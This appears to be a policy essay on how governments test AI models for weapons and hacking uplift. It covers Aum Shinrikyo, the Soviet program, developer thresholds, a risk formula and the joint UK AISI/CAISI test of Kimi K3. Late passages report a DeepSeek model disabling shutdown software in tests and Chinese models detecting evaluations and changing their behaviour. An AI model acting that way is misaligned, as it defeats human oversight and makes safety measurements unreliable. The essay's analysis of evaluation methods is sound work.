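To learn more about state programs without access to one, testers could give experienced scientists a long, harmless project that requires similar skills, and compare the time, staff and failed attempts with and without a model. UK AISI has said it expects to move partly in this direction, by measuring how models affect the pace of research and how much they help a range of users. Such studies would cost more than those with novices, and they would need scientists willing to spend months on a project they didn't choose. The participants would still lack a weapons program's budget and its need for secrecy.

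## Whether weapons risk depends on who the user is

A weapons program's budget and staff matter to a tester only if they change how much a model helps. The historical record on this is short and includes a cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons and a superpower that succeeded.

### A cult and a superpower

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990. It made a large amount of botulinum toxin and sprayed it from trucks near American military bases, the Imperial Palace and the Japanese parliament. The sect's crude production methods made the toxin harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. In 1993 the sect released anthrax spores over a neighborhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell, but the spores injured no one.

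Aum's chemical weapons worked better than its biological ones. On March 20, 1995, the sect released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig led the main study of the sect's weapons work, CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). He thought that trained chemists could follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

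A good chatbot could probably have helped Aum's biologists work out why their toxin was harmless. It's harder to say whether they could then have fixed it, since written advice is a poor substitute for practice. Aum was also richer than most terrorist groups, so its failures may not help much in predicting what a poorer group could do. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* points out that there are few other cases to compare it with.

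The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in 1975 but kept an offensive program. President Boris Yeltsin did not confirm that the program had existed until April 1992, according to the State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025). The program had its own institutes, including a virology center at Zagorsk that worked on turning viruses into weapons. Its scientists already had the practical skill that Aum lacked. They would have learned nothing new from a chatbot that explained how to grow a virus, but a model that designed proteins or sped up their experiments might have helped them make a worse weapon.

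### The programs Washington alleges today

The State Department's April 2025 report, which covers 2024, makes quite different allegations about biological weapons against four countries.

| Country | Main finding | Detail relevant to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive program | Can already produce and deploy biological agents |
| North Korea | Has an offensive program | Can edit genes, and improves by working with other countries and buying equipment |
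| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | Could turn legitimate research to weapons use if its leaders asked |
| China | Had a program until at least the late 1980s, and does research that raises concerns | Can probably use public AI tools for work with weapons applications |

China's is the only one of the four entries that mentions AI, but the department does not assert that China has an offensive program now. The department also thinks China probably can't make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation, a weakness that a chatbot would do little to fix.

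The firmest findings concern Russia and North Korea, but the foreign models CAISI has evaluated are Chinese. An American tester could justify this because Russian and North Korean scientists can download Chinese models. The tester would then be examining one country's models because of what two other countries might do with them, so a single list of adversaries can't determine both whose models to test and whose misuse to worry about.

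The list also changes. A State Department report from the mid-2000s named six countries, including Cuba and Syria, as possessing or pursuing biological arms, according to Arms Control Today. The list for chemical weapons is also different. In 2022 the department found that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to uphold their commitments under the chemical weapons treaty, according to *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022).

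Outsiders can't easily check these findings, because much of the intelligence behind them is secret. FAS's *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the 2020 edition for offering little evidence. Russia dismissed another edition as "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Russia would presumably deny having a program even if it had one, so its denial is weak evidence against the findings. The lack of public evidence is a bigger problem than Russia's denial for a tester who wants to build a test around the list.

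### What a model adds for each kind of user

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the research on uplift by type of user. According to the review, lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but they still lack practical skill. Organized groups can do more with the same information because they pool skills and equipment. States start from a high level, so they may gain less in relative terms, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when specialists with advanced laboratories use it.

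Uplift may not simply fall as skill rises. Chan and colleagues think that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Experts from neighboring fields can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself are more likely to gain speed and breadth. If that's right, the largest relative gain could go to a small trained group like Aum's, which is more skilled than the novices testers usually recruit but less skilled than the state programs that worry officials.

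Chan and colleagues also single out insiders, who can bypass the checks meant to stop outsiders. The FBI concluded that an American government scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. A list of hostile states would not have included him, and a study of novices would have shown little about what he could do.

The best evidence is on novices, and the results depend heavily on whether the work is done on a computer or at a laboratory bench. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that experts had tried. The models often did better by themselves, so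 the novices were not getting the most out of them.

Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that participants in both groups of the Active Site study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models brought the 153 novices no significant gain. Those who used the models more did no better, although UK AISI has reported the opposite in its own laboratory studies.

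Together these results suggest that who the user is matters less for digital work, such as hacking, than for laboratory work, where training and equipment still matter a great deal. This inference is rough, and Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different kinds of study.

There is much less evidence on experienced scientists. In spring 2026, Anthropic had a dozen or more experts try its Mythos Preview model on biology. Their median rating of the uplift was 2 out of 4, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the company's results. They found the model a "force multiplier" that saved meaningful time but didn't consistently offer new insights. This fits the idea that experts mostly gain speed, but these are the experts' own ratings, and no comparison group did the same work without the model.

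### How developers describe the user

Developers have to decide which users to worry about when they set danger levels for their own models. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop CBRN weapons, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised this threshold again in May.

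| Date | User in the higher weapons threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programs |
| Spring 2026 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing |
| July 2026 | A well-resourced team |

The spring wording comes from *CB Threat Models*, another unofficial summary. The July wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has two weapons thresholds:

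- A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- A model crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, one that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

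The policy's example of a well-resourced team is a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The State Department says Russia has spent millions of dollars renovating a single military institute. The threshold therefore describes a wealthy cult or a new program in a poor country better than Russia's program. The March 2025 threshold included nuclear weapons, which only states have built, while the two current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons.

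The policy mentions states elsewhere, under a threshold for AI that could automate the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development. If a model reaches that threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", have become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy doesn't name any country. Its discussion of who might steal a model distinguishes those who follow a credible industry-wide safety regime from those who don't, and either group could include companies or governments from any country.

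A Chinese risk assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), also sorts users by their resources. It describes "moderately capable groups" with hundreds of researchers, PhD-level skills and facilities like those of a biotech company. Such a group is closer in size to a state program than Anthropic's team is, and the description would fit a laboratory in any country.

A model can be a real help to a state program without reaching Anthropic's higher threshold. The threshold requires the model to replace rare experts, and a program that already employs such experts could still save a lot of time by using it. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model fell short of the threshold, but with less confidence than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic reached a similar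 verdict on the successor, Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* reports that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds although the model had met only the lower one. The article proposes warning levels between the two, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles. Such levels would suit state programs, since different programs face different obstacles.

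### A formula for the added risk

A simple sum makes it easier to see what a tester gains or loses by leaving out a type of user. For each type, multiply three numbers: how many of them try to make a weapon, how much the model raises each one's chance of success, and how much harm a success does. Then add up the results:

added risk = Σ (attempts × rise in chance of success × harm per success).

Two hypothetical models can be compared by assuming for now that every success does one unit of harm. Model A raises the chance of success by 0.4 percentage points for each of 100 small trained groups, while Model B raises it by 20 points for each of three state programs.

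Model A: 100 × 0.004 × 1 = 0.4

Model B: 3 × 0.20 × 1 = 0.6

Model B is worse because it leads to 0.6 extra successes on average, compared with 0.4 for Model A. But a tester who counts fewer users gets a different answer.

| Users counted | Model A | Model B | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups and all three states | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| Small groups and one listed adversary | 0.4 | 0.2 | A |
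| Lone novices only | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Either framing can produce the wrong answer if the list of users is too short. The tester in the second row considered states but left out two. The tester in the third row named no country and still missed the risk from both models, because Model A helps only people with training and Model B helps only states.

A defender of the adversary-centered framing could argue that the second row is correct. If the other two states are allies, the tester can reasonably assign them zero harm, and 0.2 is the right figure for Model B. But this depends on the two states staying friendly and keeping control of what they make. The 0.2 figure also measures the risk to only one country, and someone concerned with the risk to everyone would still use 0.6.

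States could also do more harm with each success, since they can make larger quantities and have aircraft and missiles to deliver them. If a state's success does five times as much harm as a small group's, Model B adds

3 × 0.20 × 5 = 3.0,

compared with 0.4 for Model A. Even the tester who counts only one state now gets the right order, because that state alone adds 1.0. An incomplete list matters most when the models are close.

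### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, but a helpful model might persuade more people to try. Suppose that 100 groups each have a 1 percent chance of success without Model A, and that 150 groups try with it, each with a chance of 1.4 percent. The expected number of successes rises by

150 × 0.014 − 100 × 0.01 = 1.1,

nearly three times the earlier figure of 0.4. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy gave this kind of reason for its lower threshold, warning that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this sort of damage.

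The formula also treats harm as fixed, so it can miss the main effect of a model on an advanced program. The State Department says Russia can already produce and deploy biological agents. Its chance of making a known weapon is close to 100 percent. A model can hardly raise that chance, so the formula gives an added risk of about zero. But if a model helped such a program replace a weapon that does one unit of harm with one that does 1.5, the added harm would be half a unit.

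Because of the same ceiling, Model B's 20-point gain could only go to programs that would otherwise fail at least a fifth of the time. A new program might be in that position, but an old and successful one would not. A program that already succeeds 95 percent of the time could gain at most 5 points, and three of them would add

3 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.15

successes, fewer than the small groups using Model A.

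### Would a state use the weapon?

The formula needs a fourth factor, the chance that someone who succeeds in making a weapon goes on to use it. That chance depends on who the person or group is. A government that attacks with a biological or chemical weapon risks retaliation, and a contagious disease could spread back to its own people. An apocalyptic sect such as Aum has much less to lose.

Keep the assumption that a state's success does five times as much harm. If small groups use 80 percent of the weapons they make and states use 5 percent,

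Model A: 100 × 0.004 × 0.80 × 1 = 0.32

Model B: 3 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.15.

Model A is now about twice as bad. The two would be equal if states used about 11 percent of their weapons instead of 5. Nobody can estimate that percentage precisely enough to say whether it is above or below 11, so the ranking of these two models would depend on a guess.

The history of chemical weapons is a reason not to set the chance too low. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reports that they have killed thousands of people since 1993, despite the treaty against them and a general view that they have little military value. Syria's government, for example, used them against its own people, who couldn't retaliate in kind. Deterrence probably works best between states that can identify an attacker and hit back hard. It gives much less protection to rebels, dissidents and small countries, or to anyone if the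 attacker can hide the source of an outbreak.

A state weapons program can also be dangerous if the state never decides to attack. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. A model that helps a state run more experiments with dangerous pathogens could cause more such accidents, even if fear of retaliation keeps the weapons in storage. Governments can also threaten to use weapons they never fire. A tester who rates a state program's risk near zero because the state would be deterred leaves out both accidents and threats.

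### Testing for states without naming them

The case for giving state programs some separate attention is fairly good, since they start with different skills than other users and may gain different things from AI. It is harder to say whether testers need to have a particular state in mind.

A supporter of adversary-centered testing can answer that each program has its own weak points. North Korea improves partly by working with scientists abroad, so a model that could replace them might help it a great deal. Russia has its own experienced staff and would gain less. A test designed around an average well-resourced team could miss this difference. Testers who know a program's weak points can choose tasks that measure whether a model would fix them, much as the CrowdStrike researchers guessed which subjects might affect DeepSeek's code.

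A supporter of the actor-neutral framing can reply that testers need only a description of the obstacle. A test designed for a team with good equipment but few specialists would apply to any program like that, including ones Washington hasn't discovered. This matters because governments hide programs, and a group like Aum can have a laboratory and money without being a state.

The second reply seems to be the better guide to designing the test. Knowledge about particular countries still helps in deciding which user profiles to test first, because a small institute can't test every combination of staff, money and equipment. Intelligence agencies could supply a few realistic profiles without naming the countries, which would also make the test easier to share.

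Long, harmless projects with experienced scientists, judged on time, staff and quality as well as success, could help settle whether state programs need a separate test at all. Two comparisons would be especially useful:

- **Rankings of models.** Testers could give the same models to novices, small trained teams and large experienced teams. If the most helpful model for novices is also the most helpful for experienced teams, a novice study could serve as a warning for both. If the order changes, as it does between Models A and B, novice studies will sometimes point to the wrong model.
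- **Realistic limits.** Some experienced teams could work with older equipment or without certain specialists, to imitate particular programs. If their results were close to those of the other experienced teams, testers wouldn't need a separate test for each country.

Some of this work has begun. One of Anthropic's system cards lists a virology uplift trial and an expert exercise at a level above its standard safeguards, and another exercise at that level with CAISI. These are probably closer to a test for state programs than anything CAISI has published about Chinese models. But these tests take a lot of skilled work, and *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raises concern about Anthropic's dependence on them.

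With good results from both comparisons, testers would know how much a model helps a team with certain strengths and weaknesses, but only intelligence agencies could say whether any real program resembles that team. If the agencies are wrong, as they could easily be about a program that its government hides, the test may accurately measure how much the model helps a team unlike the real one.

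## Whether governments can test together and trust each other's results

Few governments can afford long tests with experienced scientists, and fewer still have enough intelligence about a real weapons program to compare the results with it. Most will have to rely on another country's findings. They can safely do so only if the tester would have reported the same findings had the model come from a friendly country.

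The most useful case is a test that UK AISI and CAISI ran together in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. UK AISI tries to treat all attackers alike and CAISI has instructions to track rivals, but they had to agree on a single set of results.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. They tested the model on ExploitBench, a set of 41 browser flaws, and "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

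| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that let the model run arbitrary code | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Running arbitrary code is the most serious outcome in the table because it lets an attacker take over the target.

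Some of these numbers are more certain than others. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. ExploitBench scores also vary between reports. Six days earlier, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21 percent, 3 points below the joint figure. Kimi K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 would therefore be weak evidence by itself that Kimi K3 is more capable, although it also did better on the network test. The 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is much too large to be caused by this variation.

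The simulated network was also an easy target because it had no defenders, attackers faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

Journalists framed the same results differently. Shen's headline placed the Chinese model well behind its American rivals, while TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* did not mention the country. Both headlines are accurate, but the second is more useful to a small company's security manager, who has to defend against any model capable of such an attack.

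The gap an attacker would face is also probably smaller than the one in the table. The institutes tested the closed American models with safeguards off, but the public versions have them on, so an attacker using one would probably score below 76 percent. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so anyone who downloads it can get the full 32 percent.

### Why the test covered only hacking

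Kimi K3's hosting setup limited the institutes to selected cyber tests. Its weights weren't public that week, so the institutes presumably had to send their tasks to computers that Moonshot or its partners controlled. There is little risk in sending ExploitBench, which is already public. But if the institutes had sent a secret set of questions about pathogens, the developer could have kept a copy.

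In late 2024, when UK AISI and CAISI were both still called safety institutes, they jointly tested unreleased versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for biological and hacking abilities. Both developers were American and had agreed to cooperate. Once a Chinese developer releases a model's weights, the institutes can run private biology questions on their own machines without revealing them to the developer.

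Governments would still find it harder to agree on biology results. On ExploitBench, an exploit either takes control of the program or it doesn't, and British and American officials can't easily disagree about that. In biology, they would have to judge whether advice about a failing virus culture would help a beginner. The two close allies agreed on a hacking score for Kimi K3, but that is probably the easiest kind of result to agree on.

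### Sorting by openness or by country

UK AISI usually avoids national rankings, but it accepted one in the joint report, which plots the best American models against the best Chinese ones. UK AISI summarized the finding as Kimi K3 trailing the leading American models. In the same month, UK AISI published its own study, which sorted similar models by whether their weights were open.

That study, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, used 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each, and a group of simulated networks that included "The Last Ones". UK AISI found that leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

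CAISI and UK AISI have both tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it's possible to check whether their different labels corresponded to different measurements.

| Model | CAISI's result | UK AISI's result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking similar to Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Short tasks similar to Opus 4.6, 4 months older; networks similar to Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind across five subjects | Short tasks similar to Opus 4.5, 5 months older; networks below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

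Both institutes matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model on short hacking tasks. Their figures for V4 Pro differ more, but CAISI's covers science, mathematics and other subjects as well as hacking, so the choice of tests could easily explain the difference. The framing seems to have affected the labels and not the scores, though this comparison covers only two models and two institutes that work closely together.

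The labels matter because they suggest different policies. It helps to sort some of the models both ways at once:

| | Open weights | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| **American** | gpt-oss | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 |
| **Chinese** | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 | Alibaba's most powerful recent model |

In mid-2026 the gap between American and Chinese models was about the same as the gap between closed and open ones, because the leading closed models were American and the leading open models were Chinese. This could change. Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. If they imposed such limits, China could stay as close behind America as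 before while the best model a criminal could download fell further behind.

UK AISI's label emphasizes misuse, which a developer can do little to prevent after publishing a model's weights. UK AISI therefore treats the gap as time to prepare and endorses the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defense. It also points to work on safer training, auditing and access for open models. These policies would apply equally if an American company published a dangerous model.

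Sorting by country suggests bans on Chinese models in government contracts, limits on American companies that host them, and measures against copying. These policies may reduce dependence on a rival, but they do little about misuse. Barring federal contractors from using GLM-5.2, for example, wouldn't stop a hacker who has already downloaded it. Better network defenses can help limit misuse, but they wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from planting a hidden trigger in a model that Americans use.

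A government with both worries needs to sort models both ways. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recommends that policymakers start from a detailed understanding of how people deploy Chinese open models. This is sensible because a Qwen model that answers questions about holiday bookings poses a different problem from one that writes code for a power company.

UK AISI also measured cost, which a gap in months leaves out. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could therefore make

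85 / 1.19 ≈ 71

runs with V4 Pro. The extra runs would help if the weaker model sometimes succeeds by luck, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

### Does naming a rival damage trust?

The adversary-centered framing doesn't explain why China is outside the international network. The network held its first meeting in November 2024 without China as a member, seven months before Lutnick gave CAISI its instructions about adversaries.

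The United States had a leading role at that first meeting, which its Departments of Commerce and State hosted. The network announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according to CAISI, which was then called the US AI Safety Institute. By December 2025 the United States was an ordinary member and Britain had become the coordinator. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology attributed the network's new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

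The current American administration can probably support a name about measurement more easily than one about safety. In principle, the Chinese government could too, since measuring something doesn't commit a government to any policy, but the membership is still the original ten.

The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself as China's counterpart to the other countries' institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw several obstacles to American cooperation with it, including Washington's emphasis on the opportunities of AI and hawkish attitudes in both countries. Carnegie also suspected that Beijing backed the association mainly to have a place in global discussions, and that economic growth was Beijing's more immediate priority. A more neutral CAISI would remove only some of these obstacles.

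CAISI's evaluations have not kept the two governments from talking either. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that in September 2026, about a year after the first DeepSeek evaluation, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Two months later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said humans should stay involved in military decisions, and that China's short record of the meeting gave little more detail. These agreements are not joint testing, but they are strong evidence that naming China as an adversary does not rule out all cooperation.

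Much of the distrust has little to do with tests. When American AI leaders called for slower development in September, China's foreign ministry described the call as fearmongering. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote in a widely read blog post that month that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI to everyone openly and cheaply. Liu's complaint was about who would control the technology, and a more politely worded evaluation wouldn't have addressed it.

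The harm from naming rivals is more likely to occur among the testers themselves. A Chinese scientist who wanted to compare methods with CAISI would have to justify to a superior helping a center instructed to look for flaws in "adversary" systems. An American official who wanted to work with Chinese testers would have a similar problem. Such conversations leave no public record, so it's hard to know how many exchanges never took place.

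### What Chinese testers publish

If Chinese institutes tested for completely different dangers, a shared test would be little use to them. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research center under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies in July 2026 to help build a national safety benchmark. The benchmark will cover 31 risks and six broad qualities (content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness), and will also test resistance to jailbreaks. Weapons aren't one of the six headings, although questions about them could come under content safety.

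Other Chinese work is closer to what Western institutes do. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models, and its findings resembled those of Western labs, according to the newsletter Import AI. Thorbecke reports that the third version of Beijing's AI safety framework, from September 2026, explicitly includes the risk of losing control of AI.

Chinese testers also criticize Chinese models. In July 2025 CAICT, a government-linked research academy, published safety ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Most of the detailed results were anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a buyer couldn't use them to avoid a particular model.

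Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, ran 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek model in October 2026, without money or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne reported that the model, after a warning that shutdown was imminent, disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, but in only 2 percent when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. These tests concern control of the model, not weapons, but they are useful evidence about trust because a Chinese group published an unflattering result about one of the country's best-known companies.

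The developers themselves have disclosed much less. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and just nine had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The remaining

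857 − 31 − 813 = 13

releases presumably had some disclosure that didn't fit a specific model.

This is a poor record, but the percentage is an imperfect measure of it. It counts a small experimental model the same as a flagship, so a company that publishes many minor models will look worse than one that publishes a few large ones. A company may also have run tests that it kept private. And because the percentage covers only Chinese companies, it can't show that they are worse than others.

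A ranking by an American group, the Future of Life Institute, is more helpful for that comparison. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a substantial gap between the top three companies and the next tier, which consisted of xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. xAI and Meta are American, so a regulator who used nationality as a guide to safety practices would have been too lenient with them.

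The Chinese companies have also begun to disclose more. Thorbecke reports that Tencent became the first major Chinese AI company to publish a system card with evaluations by outside testers, an 81-page document on its Hy4 model. A buyer or a foreign institute can at least check a document like that.

### Whether publicity puts pressure on developers

Supporters of CAISI's approach could take these changes as evidence that outside testing works. Refusal rates for ByteDance's and Tencent's models had earlier recovered only after public benchmarks showed how far they had fallen. After the joint test found that Kimi K3 would readily attempt attacks, Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

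Z.ai announced on August 14, 2026, about three weeks after the joint report on Kimi K3, that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. In the meantime, it let only selected security partners use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios.

Z.ai had good reason to be careful. It had trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practice. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model also became much better at building exploits, which the company hadn't intended. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2, 32.2 for Kimi K3 and 78.0 for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

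Those figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match the ones from the British and American governments. Z.ai may have copied them or obtained the same results itself. Either way, without any treaty or membership in a network, a Chinese company reported its own model's dangerous abilities on the same scale that two Western governments had used.

It's harder to show that foreign publicity caused the delay. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about such models on August 17, three days after Z.ai's announcement, so his warning came too late to be a cause. The joint report came early enough, but so did the news that Chinese regulators might restrict advanced models. Thorbecke sees pressure from debates abroad and increasingly from within China, where officials are planning a law to cover the whole life cycle of AI. A company may also hold back a dangerous model because a disaster would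 be bad for business.

Z.ai claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical. The two-week delay was long enough to repair some flaws but too short to get the repairs onto every hospital's computers. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used or altered the model once the weights were public. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their models that are most capable of exploiting flaws, and can keep that rule for as long as they like.

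If publicity does work, a tester can create it by naming the developer, without calling its country an adversary. Moonshot can respond to the finding that Kimi K3 attempts attacks on request, but it can't change the fact that it is Chinese. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* names neither companies nor countries, so it doesn't put this pressure on developers. Leaving out company names seems to go further than neutrality requires.

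A defender of the adversary-centered framing can reasonably reply that rivalry gives governments a reason to test. American testers published results on named Chinese models before British testers did, because the White House wanted to know about China in particular. The Chinese government may be less receptive to a test that names an adversary, but a test can't put pressure on anyone if nobody funds it.

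### Blind tests and a third government

So far the main evidence that framing doesn't change the scores is two institutes agreeing about a few models. Someone could test the idea directly by hiding the developer's country from the people who make the important choices:

1. One team loads several models behind the same interface and gives each a code name. The set includes American and Chinese open-weight models of similar ability, and perhaps a European one.
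2. A second team, which knows only the code names, sets up and runs the tests with the same budget for each model.
3. A third team writes down its conclusions, including how dangerous each model is and what governments should do about it.
4. Only then does the first team reveal the names.

The second step matters because a tester's effort can change a score, as UK AISI found when it spent two weeks improving the software around one model. In its study of open and closed models, UK AISI didn't try to get the most out of the open ones and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly. A team that worked harder on its own country's models could create a gap of several points without being dishonest, but it couldn't plausibly create the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the American models.

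Blinding would be imperfect, since a model may reveal who made it when asked, or indicate its origin by repeating an official line about Taiwan. Hacking tasks offer fewer such clues than conversation. Testers could also write down which country they think each model comes from, so that the first team could check how well the blinding worked.

The framing probably affects the conclusions more than it affects the scores, and a cheaper experiment could measure its effect on the conclusions. Researchers could give 200 officials the same page of results for an invented model, telling half of them that the developer is Chinese and the other half that it is Canadian. If 70 officials in the first group recommended restrictions and only 40 in the second did, the label would have raised support for restrictions by 30 percentage points. Some of that difference might be reasonable, because a Chinese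 developer raises worries about influence and sabotage that a Canadian one doesn't. To isolate the label's effect on judgments of weapons risk, the researchers would have to ask the officials separately how much the model would help an attacker.

Both countries have precedents for anonymous results. UK AISI's tests of May 2024 covered five unnamed models, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, and CAICT withheld most names in its ratings. In each case, the testers knew which model they were running, even though readers didn't.

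A third government could provide a different kind of check by repeating the tests. Singapore is an obvious candidate because it belongs to the network, has close ties to both Washington and Beijing, and already has a private laboratory that tests Chinese models. Its officials could download Kimi K3, run ExploitBench and see whether they also got about 32 percent, but they would need Britain's help to repeat the network test. To repeat the American side of the comparison, they would need the developers to provide closed models with the safeguards off. So far, CAISI and UK AISI have obtained such models only through agreements built up over years.

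Governments that repeat a test can also repeat its mistakes. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the Singapore laboratory, Neo Research, found that several Chinese models could tell when they were being tested and changed their behavior. Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on the laboratory's measure of this awareness. Fangcun had the same worry about its DeepSeek results. If a model hides an ability whenever it recognizes a test, three governments could all get the same wrong result.

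China could take part in a replication without joining the network. A Chinese institute could run ExploitBench on gpt-oss while CAISI ran it on Kimi K3, and each could then rerun the other's test. Both models are open and the benchmark is public, so neither side would have to share a secret or trust the other's computers. Biology would be much harder, because a government that handed over its best questions about pathogens would also reveal what it considers dangerous.
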